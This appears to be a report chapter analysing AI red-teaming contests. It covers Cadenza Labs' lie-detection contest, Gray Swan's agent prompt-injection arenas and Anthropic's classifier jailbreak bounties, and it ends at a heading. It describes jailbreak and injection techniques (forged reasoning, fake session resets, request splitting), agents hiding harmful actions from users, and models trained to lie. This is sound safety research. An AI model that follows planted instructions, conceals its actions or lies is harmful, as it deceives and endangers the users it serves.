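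In Cadenza Labs' lie-detection contest, red teams got models to lie, by instruction or by extra training, and labelled each answer as a lie or honest. Blue teams built detectors without seeing the test data. Under the organisers' definition, a model lies if it states something it believes to be false, and its beliefs are whatever it says consistently when nothing pushes it to lie. Cadenza Labs' *Red Team* call for proposals offered each red team $10,000, up to $2,000 for computing, and another $15,000 for delivering a dataset that met an agreed specification. The contest's official page, Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), lists nine red teams and a prize pool of $50,000 for the blue teams. If all nine red teams earned the full amount, they received $225,000 in total, excluding computing, and most of the contest's money went into producing the lies and labels.

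The labels let the organisers measure two kinds of error. Suppose a detector flags 150 of 200 lies and 20 of 200 honest answers. It has missed 25% of the lies and wrongly flagged 10% of the honest answers. A company monitoring a real chatbot could investigate the flagged answers and find out how many were honest, but it would not learn about the missed lies, because they were never flagged.

Both rates matter when lies are rare. If the same detector monitored 100,000 answers, of which 100 were lies, it would catch 75 lies and raise 9,990 false alarms, or about 133 for every lie it caught. A detector that does well in a contest with equal numbers of lies and honest answers could therefore be useless in practice.

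The contest ranked detectors by AUROC, which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. AUROC does not depend on how high a score should trigger an alarm, but anyone using the detector would have to choose that threshold.

### Early results and doubtful labels

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that competed, published an account of the contest before the organisers had announced the final placings. Thirty teams signed up and 19 submitted detectors. During July 2026, teams could see their scores on two validation sets, which were separate from the hidden test data. The contest had a black-box track and a white-box track. Black-box detectors could process a conversation, prompt the suspect model and query a small trusted model, while white-box detectors could also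 use the suspect model's internal activity.

| Detector | Black-box AUROC | White-box AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' best baseline | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| EleutherAI | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| SAIN Groningen, which led on the last day | About 0.95 | About 0.97 |

The organisers mainly wanted to know how much access to a model's internals helps. On these figures, it added only about 0.02 for the two leading teams. EleutherAI's white-box entry was mostly its black-box method with some extra signals, and its team suspects the same of other strong entries. Detectors that relied only on internal activity often did well on one kind of lie and worse than chance on another.

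These scores probably overstate how well the detectors work. Teams could submit every 30 minutes, so they had many chances to tune their methods to the two validation sets. One of the sets was also too easy, since the organisers' black-box baseline scored 0.96 on it and only about 0.56 on the other. Many of the lies concerned facts that a second model could check, such as the capital of a country.

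To test whether its approach actually detected lies, EleutherAI took 60 trivia questions that a model always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and paired each one with the same reply, that the model did not know the answer. The reply was a lie only for the first 60. Its wording could not reveal which replies were lies, yet three other models that read the conversations scored between 0.66 and 0.76. They seem to have used their own knowledge to guess what the first model knew. This works when the models have learned from much the same text. It may fail when the model being tested knows things that the detector does not, a case where lie detection would be badly needed.

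The labels themselves are open to doubt. Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute found in *Did you lie?* (2026) that models trained to lie for such tests often cannot be shown to believe the opposite of what they say. They also point out that proving a model is lying is circular, because a red team must first establish what the model believes, which is already a form of lie detection. This pushes red teams towards lies that some current method can expose. Tests therefore leave out the lies that no current method can expose, so the measured miss rate is likely to be too low.

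Other researchers have since used the contest's hidden test sets. *The Geometry of Lies* (November 2026) compares a new detector with the best white-box entry on each set. The researchers fixed their main analysis before reading any test data, which protects against the tuning that a public leaderboard encourages. They also disclosed that one of their preliminary checks failed because answers labelled as coming from a specially trained model looked like the original model's.

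Unlike in the SaTML contest, the red teams had to deliver their lies before the blue teams' detectors existed. The test was therefore fixed, although it was secret, and no red team could study a detector and then look for lies it would miss. The rules require the blue teams to release their code, so a second round could give the red teams that chance.

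## Prize competitions against AI agents

In Microsoft's email contest, participants attacked one kind of assistant running on two models. Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, runs contests that cover many kinds of agents and models from most large developers. The company sells software for testing and protecting agents, so it benefits when agents look vulnerable. However, government institutes help judge its contests, and AI developers help design and pay for them.

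Gray Swan's first contest, in September and October 2024, tested chatbots. Gray Swan counted 631 participants, who made about 100,000 attempts to jailbreak 25 models for $40,000 in prizes. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that participants often jailbroke open models from Chinese developers within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but participants could usually jailbreak them within about a day. Gray Swan then turned the contest into a permanent website, the Arena, and moved on to agents.

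### How an Arena contest works

A participant picks a task and a model on the website and tries to make the agent break its rules. The agent's tools are simulated, so a successful attack moves no money and exposes no real person's records. In one task from 2025, the agent acted as a clerk with access to the medical records of 100 patients, and the attacker had to obtain another patient's file. In another, the agent sold insulin under a legal limit of $35 a vial, and the attacker had to get it to sell at least 1,250 vials at $350 or more.

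The Agent Red Teaming Challenge ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. New tasks appeared in four weekly waves, which gave latecomers a chance to compete. The models had code names, and Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* warned that anyone who tried to identify them might be disqualified. Both measures made it harder to single out a famous company's model or look up attacks already known to work on it.

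A panel of AI judges ruled on each submission immediately, so participants could adjust their attacks and try again. Participants could appeal a ruling to human experts from the UK's AI Security Institute, who also helped calibrate the AI judges. Experts from the institute's American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), joined as co-judges. The British institute was the main sponsor, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also contributed money. These three companies helped pay for attacks on their own models but did not judge the submissions.

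Participants had to write their attacks without automated tools and keep them private until 30 days after the contest. Most of the harmful content had to come from the model, so participants could not win by getting it to repeat their own text.

| Prize | Total | Who could win it |
|---|---|---|
| Most successes | $86,000 | Those who succeeded on the most combinations of task and model |
| Shared pool | $45,000 | Everyone who succeeded, in proportion to their successes, if they earned at least $100 in all |
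| First to finish | $25,800 | The first person to complete a whole wave of tasks on a given model, at $300 each time |
| Excessive refusals | $10,000 | The 20 people who found the most harmless requests that models refused |
| Newcomers | $5,000 | The first 50 new participants to succeed |

The prize for excessive refusals served much the same purpose as the usefulness checks in defence contests. The largest prize gave anyone with a working attack good reason to try it on the other 21 models, because a second success on the same task and model added nothing to a participant's ranking.

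### The 2025 results

Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded over 62,000 times, about 3.5% of attempts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants got every model to fail repeatedly at all 44 tasks. Gray Swan (2025) listed success rates per attempt from 1.47% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning to 6.49% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. It withheld the names of seven models at their developers' request, but their rates were between 3.0% and 4.6%, so the models with the highest and lowest rates are all named.

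Agents were much more vulnerable to instructions hidden in material they read than to direct requests from the person they were serving.

| What the attacker wanted | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Pursuit of a harmful objective | 7.0% | Not reported |
| Forbidden content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| A forbidden action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All goals | 5.7% | 27.1% |

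These percentages can't be shares of the 1.8 million attempts, because an overall rate of 3.5% can't result from combining rates of 5.7% and 27.1%. Zou and colleagues describe them as averages but do not explain what they averaged. They may have given each task equal weight, although participants probably spent most of their attempts on the hard tasks. The gap between direct and indirect attacks is therefore more informative than either figure alone.

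Differences between the tasks may also explain part of the gap, since participants attacked some agents directly and others indirectly. But indirect attacks succeeded more often in all three categories that included both, and caused forbidden actions almost nine times as often. A likely reason is that developers had spent years training models to refuse harmful requests from users, while an agent has to rely on tool outputs to do its job.

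Common methods included imitating the developer's standing instructions, pretending that a new session had begun, and forging the model's own reasoning. Attackers were forging reasoning months before an entrant reported a related weakness in gpt-oss-20b, and more than a year before OpenAI announced that GPT-Red had found a "novel" attack of this kind.

### A benchmark made of successful attacks

After the contest, Zou and colleagues filtered the successful attacks with a stricter AI judge and kept up to five for each combination of task and model. This left 4,700 attacks out of a possible 4,840. They named the collection the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark and ran it on 19 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the contest.

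In this test, a model counted as failing a task if any of the attacks tried on that task succeeded. With one attack per task, models failed between 20% and 60% of the tasks. With ten, most models failed nearly all of them. Such a steep rise is to be expected from repeated attempts. If each attack had an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%.

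The benchmark figures are far higher than the contest's 3.5% because every attack in the collection had already worked on at least one model. The benchmark figures measure the risk from an attacker who already has proven attacks, while the contest figure also counts the failed attempts made while searching for them.

Zou and colleagues planned to keep the leaderboard private and update the attacks through further contests so that this fixed test would not become outdated. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its latest models already did so well on commonly used robustness tests that the tests could no longer measure improvement.

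Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large collection of attacks may consist of one attack repeated many times, and reports that training on more prompt injections left agents easier to hijack. A contest that pays for each successful attack is particularly likely to produce such repetition.

### Attacks that the user does not notice

Gray Swan's next large contest on agents, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, added the requirement that the agent's final reply to the user not reveal the harmful action it had carried out. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that users mostly read only this reply. Many products also show a log of the agent's actions, but these logs are often too long and complicated for people to check.

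One task closely resembled the inbox example, except that the message to be hidden was about a contract deadline. In another, a user asked a shopping agent to post a five-star review. The attacker had to make it post a one-star review instead and tell the user it had posted five stars.

Two judges examined the attacks. The "tool judge" was a program that checked whether the agent had taken the specified action, such as running a particular command. The "prompt judge" was an AI model that read the agent's last turn, but not the attacker's text, and scored it from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria. One was always concealment, and another might be whether the agent gave the user a false reason for what it had done.

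In 32 of the 41 scenarios, both judges had to approve the attack. Seven scenarios used only the tool judge, so an attack there could count even if the agent's reply revealed it. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026), a summary for Gray Swan, describes concealment as a condition of every success, which overstates how consistently the contest enforced it.

The requirement lowered the success rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also satisfied the prompt judge, for a final rate of 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, only 24% of the harmful actions satisfied the prompt judge and the final rate was 0.5%, which implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. The final rate is the right one for attacks that go unnoticed, but some attacks, such as deleting a user's files, do lasting damage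 even if the agent reports them.

### Tool use, coding and computer use

Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 by attacking 13 models. They made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634 for judging. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, which is 3.2% of attempts and 12.8% of submissions. The results exclude four scenarios from a pilot round. Participants successfully attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 remaining scenarios and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13.

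| Type of agent | Scenarios | What the agent does | Successes per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 18 | Calls tools for shopping, healthcare, finance or the home | 4.82% |
| Computer use | 8 | Reads the screen and operates the mouse and keyboard | 3.13% |
| Coding | 15 | Runs commands and changes code in a software project | 2.51% |

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that coding agents did best because the organisers based those scenarios on transcripts of real coding sessions, which may resemble the models' safety training. In the tool-use scenarios, an AI model or a prepared script supplied the tools' replies. If this explanation is right, tool-using agents might also do better in more realistic tests. But the coding tasks may just have been harder to attack, and the contest provides no way to tell which explanation is correct.

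The order was not the same for every model. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 16.2% of attempts when it operated a computer and 8.9% when it used tools. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 also succeeded more often when it operated a computer (1.1%) than when it used tools (0.6%). A company choosing a model for one type of agent should look at the results for that type as well as the overall ranking.

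Successful attacks accumulated at a roughly constant rate throughout the contest. Dziemian takes this as a sign that more effort always produces more successful attacks. However, the organisers removed only exact duplicates, so participants could add to the total by changing a few words of an attack that already worked. Attackers may well have been running out of new ideas even while they kept producing successful prompts.

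An AI model sorted the attempts into 27 strategies. Forged reasoning had the highest success rate, at 4.3%, but most of the others succeeded in 3% to 4% of attempts. Switching languages, which had worked well on GPT-4 in 2023, succeeded in only 1.9%. These small differences suggest that the choice of strategy mattered less than how well the attacker carried it out and which model was the target. The categories are also rough, because the average attempt combined about four strategies.

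### Attacks that work on other models

An attack transfers if it was found on one model and also works on another. To measure transfer, Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all. They ran each attack on the 13 contest models, including the one it had originally worked on, and on two others.

| Model on which the attacks had first succeeded | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
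|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | At least 50% when repeated | 44% to 81% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1% to 5% | Over 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that beat the strongest model therefore often worked on other models, while attacks that beat weak models rarely worked on strong ones. Dziemian and colleagues think an attack can overcome strong safety training only by exploiting something basic about how models follow instructions, and that other models share this weakness. They think simpler tricks work only where the training is poor. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* gives a similar explanation but presents it only as a possibility.

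The contest's design may have exaggerated the pattern. Participants could take an attack that had worked on several weaker models and adapt it for Opus, so some of the attacks that beat Opus had probably already worked on other models. The mix of scenarios may also matter. Only 44 attacks in the collection came from Opus, mostly from the 13 scenarios in which participants had beaten it, which were presumably among the easier ones. The 276 attacks from Qwen must have come from at least 31 scenarios, because no scenario could supply more than nine, and nobody had beaten Opus in many of those. Comparing attacks within the same scenario would show how much of the asymmetry remains.

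Some of it would probably remain, because Zou and colleagues found the same pattern in 2025 with different models and tasks. They also found that models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. In the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou put the transfer rate between models in that contest at 15% to 50%.

Some attacks worked on different tasks and models with only minor changes. In the later contest, one participant succeeded across 21 scenarios and nine models with 63 nearly identical attacks, which told the agent that it was in a simulation. In 2025, a single template succeeded on 58% of the tasks with Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% with Llama 3.3 70B, with little changed except the harmful request.

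When attacks transfer between models, using one model as a safety check on another is riskier. Suppose a company has a second agent review the first one's actions, and each is fooled by 5% of attacks. If their failures were independent, 0.25% of attacks would get past both, but if the same attacks fooled both, 5% would. The contest results suggest that the true figure would often lie between the two, and that a reviewer from the same developer would add less protection than one from a different developer.

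A single success can also be unreliable. The contest had judged each attack only once, and many successful attacks failed when repeated on the same model. Another Gray Swan contest, in May 2025, partly addressed this. According to Gray Swan's *Dangerous Reasoning*, it ran some types of attack on several prepared test cases so that a participant couldn't win with a lucky result.

### More capable models are not always harder to attack

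Dziemian and colleagues compared how often attacks on each model succeeded with the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. The correlation was -0.31, so attacks tended to succeed slightly less often on more capable models. The square of this figure is about 0.1, which means capability accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in attack success rates.

Even that weak relationship could be a coincidence. If capability and resistance were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would still appear about 30% of the time with only 13 models. But the result does not prove that they are unrelated. With this sample, the correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.55 in either direction to pass the usual statistical threshold, so a moderate link could easily have gone undetected.

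In two comparisons, a model's capability did not predict how well it resisted attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, both scored about 85% on the science questions, but 8.5% of attacks on Gemini succeeded, compared with 4.8% on Kimi. In the 2025 contest, the rates for GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 2.4% and 2.6%, although Zou and colleagues describe GPT-4.5 as ten times larger and much more capable.

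In some model families, the more capable models resisted attacks better. The attack success rate fell from 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. When the researchers repeated the 2,679 attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. The newer or larger models may also have had better safety training, so these comparisons do not show that capability itself provides protection. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training methods matter more than its capability.

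The evidence is mixed on whether extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before answering, helps models resist attacks. In 2025, it lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failure rate from 1.6% to 1.5%, but OpenAI's o3-mini had a failure rate of 4.7% with more reasoning and 4.2% with less. In the later study's repeated attacks, Kimi K2 failed 30% of the time with reasoning and 35% without it. The later contest's organisers turned reasoning off for most models but not for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 or Claude Haiku 4.5, so the ranking does not compare all the models under the same conditions.

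CAISI says such comparisons can help organisations understand the risks of different models before adopting one. This seems reasonable for large differences, such as 0.5% versus 8.5%, but less convincing for small ones. Dziemian and colleagues also warn against treating the percentages as measures of security in real use.

### What the attackers knew

Participants in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena had advantages that most real attackers lack. They saw the whole conversation before the agent read their text, and they knew which action they had to cause and which tools the agent had already used. Someone who sends a malicious email to a stranger would have to discover or guess these things. The organisers also turned off the filters that some developers normally place around their models.

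Other rules limited attackers. They could plant only one piece of text, and the agent had a single turn to act on it, though it could use several tools in that turn. A real attacker might send a series of messages, each building on the last. The ban on automation, if it applied as it had in 2025, also excluded software like GPT-Red. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks. The bound may hold for the average participant, but it is doubtful for the best attackers, because the rates include many clumsy attempts by beginners.

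Results were very different in a smaller public contest where attackers knew less. Irarrázaval (2026), in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, invited anyone to email an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 and try to make it reveal a secret file. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and none succeeded. If these attacks had worked as often as those on Opus 4.5 in the Arena, about 30 would have succeeded.

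The two contests also differed in other ways. Irarrázaval used a newer model, gave it explicit rules against revealing the file, and told it not to reply to emails. Participants therefore got almost no feedback and sent about three emails each, whereas the Arena's participants averaged 585 attempts. The assistant also processed some emails in batches at first, so obvious attacks made it more likely to treat later emails as attacks. After about 500 emails, it had recorded in its notes that the messages were probably a security exercise. The result is encouraging for people who run such assistants, but it does not show what a patient attacker could achieve if they could watch the assistant work.

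### Who takes part, and why

Most of the activity in these contests comes from a few people. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the 50 most active participants, about 11% of the total, accounted for roughly 88% of the activity. In 2025, five people tied for first place, each with 924 different combinations of task and model. That was presumably the maximum, since all five stopped at the same number.

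Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that a small number of skilled people had a large influence on their results. They note that most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers, and that attacks did not clearly succeed more often against models with more attackers. This makes it less likely that some models did well only because few people attacked them. But the attackers' skill may still have varied between models. If several of the best participants had concentrated on one model, it would have looked weaker than it was.

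The contests produce attacks cheaply. In 2025, the organisers paid about $2.80 in prizes for each successful attack, not counting computing and staff. Only 161 people, about 8% of participants, won money. The ten highest-ranked together won almost $54,000, nearly a third of the prize pool, and the highest earner made $9,262 for a month's effort. Some of the others probably hoped for a job. The top ten also won fast-tracked interviews at Gray Swan and the AI Security Institute, and Gray Swan (2025) reported hiring more than ten contractors from among the Arena's participants.

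Competitors did not need formal training, at least at first. Kahn reports that the best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Agents have since made the work more technical, because an attacker may have to set up a test environment and understand a web page or a software project before writing an attack. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack the leading models.

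The figures fit that statement but do not prove it. Participation fell from nearly 2,000 people in the 2025 challenge to 464 in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, but the later contest was shorter and offered less than a quarter of the prize money. The Arena's online community has stayed at about 15,000 members, though Fredrikson said it would be shrinking without the company's efforts to keep people involved. Membership of a chat group is also a poor measure of how many people compete.

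### The October 2026 relaunch

On 20 October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with its largest contest so far, Indirect Prompt Injection Black. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes, more than seven times the prize money for the previous indirect injection contest. Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios each week until 2 November.

The new site also tries to attract and train beginners, with introductory challenges that stay open between contests, certificates for people who complete the training, and a route into paid testing for the best performers. Gray Swan competes for these people with the security company CrowdStrike, which, according to its *Agents of Chaos*, ran its own $100,000 contest on agents in September.

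More capable agents also make the contests riskier. An agent that can write code and use a computer might escape the simulated environment and affect real systems. Gray Swan and outside testers therefore try to break out of each environment, and the company monitors the agents for signs that one has escaped through a previously unknown flaw. A human participant must stay in charge of each agent, and anyone who ignores an agent that is doing something it shouldn't is barred from that contest and later ones. Kahn also reports that the public Arena offers only models with safeguards. Gray Swan sometimes tests models without safeguards in private contests, but only with vetted participants who have signed confidentiality agreements.

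Developers have since released successors to the models in both earlier contests, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the published success rates do not describe their current products. In March 2026, Gray Swan promised quarterly updates to keep up with such changes, but at the start of December its *Latest News* page listed no results from the new contest.

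## Challenges to break a single safeguard

Gray Swan's contests spread attackers over many models and tasks and pay them for each success. A developer that wants to know whether one safeguard works can instead give everyone the same target and a single, difficult goal. Anthropic did this twice with its Constitutional Classifiers, filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Nobody reached the goal in the first challenge, which lasted two months, but somebody did within a week in the second.

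### The filters and the first bounty

The filters are language models that work alongside Claude. One reads the user's message, the other reads Claude's answer as Claude writes it, and either can stop the exchange. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company began their training with a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden content that allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. Claude used the list to write many practice conversations, including translations and imitations of known jailbreaks, and the filters learned from these. If a new kind of attack appears, Anthropic can extend the list and retrain the filters without changing Claude.

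In the first challenge, Anthropic invited independent jailbreakers to attack a prototype safeguard on the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Participants received ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get detailed answers to all ten. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none found a universal jailbreak.

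The prototype was impractical for a real product because, as Anthropic acknowledged, it refused too many harmless questions and needed a lot of computing. The bounty therefore tested a filter that customers were unlikely to encounter and that might have failed the usefulness checks in defence contests.

Anthropic then built a more practical version of the filters and tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. The filters reduced the share of prompts that worked from 86% to 4.4%. They increased computation by about 24% and refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points, though the increase in refusals was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. However, about 440 prompts still worked, and these attacks were fixed in advance.

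### The public demo

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack the new version. The demo had eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of effort. Its chart also shows 339 people passing the first level, so the count seems to leave out anyone who tried but didn't pass a level.

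Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants, one of them a team of two, did so on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic decided only one of the four had used a universal jailbreak. It called another borderline because the attacker had to supply parts of the last answer and rework the prompt for several other questions. HackerOne, which ran the challenge with Anthropic, reports in *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* that the remaining two passed the levels with several different jailbreaks.

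The demo began without prize money. On the third day, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass every level and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal jailbreak. Different entrants won these prizes, and Anthropic later decided to pay the other two finishers as well, bringing the total to $55,000. Participants therefore had no financial reason to try during the first two of the five days without a break.

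The most successful methods included codes, role-play, prompt injection and harmless words that stood in for dangerous ones. Several of these worked because the second filter checked only Claude's answer, so it could miss a harmful answer whose meaning depended on the question.

Anthropic had Claude judge each answer automatically by comparing it with one from an internal model that had no safeguards. An answer passed if the two shared enough detail. This is a sensible way to catch vague or evasive answers, but it does not show that the instructions would work, since the model without safeguards could also be wrong.

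The judge also made mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic found that about 1% of the ungraded answers to that question would have passed with a judge that decoded them better and did not refuse. Across all questions, rerunning the grading would have changed 0.26% of the grades. Most of the people affected had submitted again. But only six entrants passed the seventh level, so one wrong decision near the end could have changed the main result. Anthropic regraded the submissions of the two who had failed the last question, and the number of finishers stayed at four.

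Anthropic points to two features that made the demo easier than a real attack. The judge told participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to find out by following the instructions, which is slow and difficult. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, whereas in a live product it could investigate users who repeatedly set them off and close the gap they were exploiting. The first advantage is hard to dispute. The second matters only if Anthropic would notice a real attacker in time, and someone who spread the attempts over many accounts might escape attention. A real attacker could also take longer than a week.

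### Universal and partial jailbreaks

On the day the demo opened, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers* that he was disappointed Anthropic had asked for a single universal jailbreak. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also have revealed worrying gaps. The announcement that nobody had won the first bounty omitted how many of the ten questions the best attacks had answered.

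Requiring a jailbreak to answer every question can leave a lot of partial success uncounted. If a jailbreak had an 80% chance of working on each question, independently of the others, it would answer all ten questions only 11% of the time, and all eight only 17% of the time. FAR.AI's leaderboard study required success on 75% of requests, so it would have counted the same jailbreak as universal. A claim that a safeguard has no known universal jailbreak therefore means little without the threshold for "universal".

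The best argument for Anthropic's goal is that building a weapon takes many steps, so a person who gets one answer is still far from succeeding. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the same reasoning for the company's own safeguards, which are meant to interrupt a chain of steps at several points. A jailbreak that works on every question would also help an attacker with little skill, who needs assistance throughout.

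However, some attackers need help with only one or two steps and can get the rest elsewhere. Willison put the demo's first question, about protective measures for handling a nerve agent, to R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and R1 answered it. The two finishers who used several jailbreaks also pose a problem for Anthropic's definition. They had to do more work, but they still got detailed answers to all eight questions, which is what a criminal would want. Universal jailbreaks deserve the larger prize, but a developer that reports only on them leaves out attacks that could do serious harm.

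### What hours without a break can prove

At best, the first bounty's 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak put the rate of such jailbreaks below about one per 1,000 hours, with 95% confidence. This calculation is the author's, not Anthropic's, and it assumes that every hour of effort has the same small chance of producing a universal jailbreak. If the true rate were one per 1,000 hours, 3,000 hours would produce three on average, and the chance of none would be e⁻³, or about 5%.

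The demo's result, one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours, is consistent with this. If that were the true rate, a 3,000-hour bounty would end without a winner about 44% of the time. Counting the borderline jailbreak as a second success would lower the figure to 20%, which is still not unusual. Going by these numbers alone, the version in the demo may have been no weaker than the prototype.

But it also matters how the hours are divided among participants. The bounty's participants spent about 16 hours each on average, whereas in later tests of the same type of filter, people who found a universal jailbreak reported needing 27 hours on average. The two figures come from different measurements, but they suggest that many participants stopped before they had a realistic chance of finding one. Thirty people working 100 hours each might have done much better than 183 people working 16 hours each,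 for about the same total.

The timing of the demo's four successes also suggests that attackers build on their earlier work. All four came in the last two days of the week. If people had worked evenly through the week and success had been equally likely at any time, the chance of this would have been less than 1%. Successes would tend to come late if attackers were learning how the filters behaved and if the prize had encouraged the best of them to continue.

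Between the challenges, Anthropic also changed the filters and reduced the number of questions from ten to eight. The bounty was by invitation and covered several kinds of weapon, while the demo was open to anyone, covered only chemical weapons and had an instant judge. Any of these changes could have affected the result, so the break doesn't show that the lighter filters were to blame.

The demo's universal jailbreak showed that the filters could fail across the whole set of questions, but one success is a poor basis for estimating how often such breaks occur. Even if every hour of testing were equally likely to produce a break, one in 3,700 hours would be compatible with any rate from about one per 660 hours to one per 146,000. That range includes rates that would worry any developer and rates that might be good enough for most purposes.

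### The successor system

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways attackers had beaten Anthropic's previous filter design. Attackers either split a forbidden request into pieces that looked harmless separately or got Claude to disguise its answer. The new filter reads the answer together with the question, which makes both tricks easier to spot.

Reading everything this way takes a lot of computation, so the final version has two stages. A linear probe, which takes very little computation, examines Claude's internal activity during every conversation. It passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a separate language model, and the system uses both results to determine whether to block the answer. In a trial on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal and used 3.5% as much computation as the older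 design.

Cunningham and colleagues tested four systems through a bounty that paid up to $25,000 or $35,000, depending on the round. Payments rose with the number of questions an attack answered, which partly addresses Willison's objection. The researchers also counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", attacks that answered at least six of the eight questions with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model. The last column of the table counts attacks that answered all eight questions in that much detail.

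| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate filters for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| The same approach, with a cheaper model screening first | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final version, with the linear probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Cunningham and colleagues report that nobody found a universal jailbreak in the final version during an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming. This result depends on the stricter of two definitions in their paper. The looser one, in a footnote, requires only that a jailbreak consistently work on a majority of the questions in a field, and the attack found through the bounty got answers to at least six of eight questions.

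The final version also faced only 198,000 attempts, whereas the older design had four complete breaks in 695,000. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce no complete breaks about 32% of the time. The count of high-risk vulnerabilities is somewhat better evidence, since at the older design's rate the same number of attempts would produce one or fewer only about 12% of the time. Both figures are the author's calculations and treat attempts as interchangeable. Anthropic also changed the rules in the attackers' favour for the last two systems by giving participants sample questions with the marking criteria and raising the top prize, although it also replaced half of the questions. The final version is probably harder to break than the older design, but the bounty does not establish by how much.

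The results for the third system are a clearer warning that a bounty can attract many attempts without attracting the people or methods most likely to succeed. Participants made 569,000 attempts on it without finding an attack that got it to answer every question in enough detail. Expert red-teamers working outside the bounty then found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. Cunningham and colleagues disclose this in a footnote and do not report a comparable expert attack on the final version.

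Total effort can also overstate how much work a break takes. High-risk vulnerabilities in the third system took their finders 33 hours on average, and the only one in the final version took 30. A skilled person could do that in a working week. The much larger totals consist mostly of other people's failed attempts, and matter to an attacker only as a sign of how unlikely a typical participant is to succeed.

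A successful jailbreak can still leave the attacker with a worse model. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science while applying two attacks of the kind that had beaten the older design. Its score fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and to 32% with the other. An attacker who gets past the filters this way may receive detailed instructions that are wrong. But since one attack lowered the score much less than the other, attackers may be able to find others that do less damage to the answers.

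The filters also depend on the software around them. During development and red-teaming, Anthropic's researchers found that ordinary bugs in this software could let forbidden answers through, however good the filters were. Attacks on the complete system can expose bugs that a test of the filters alone would miss.

### OpenAI's biology bounties

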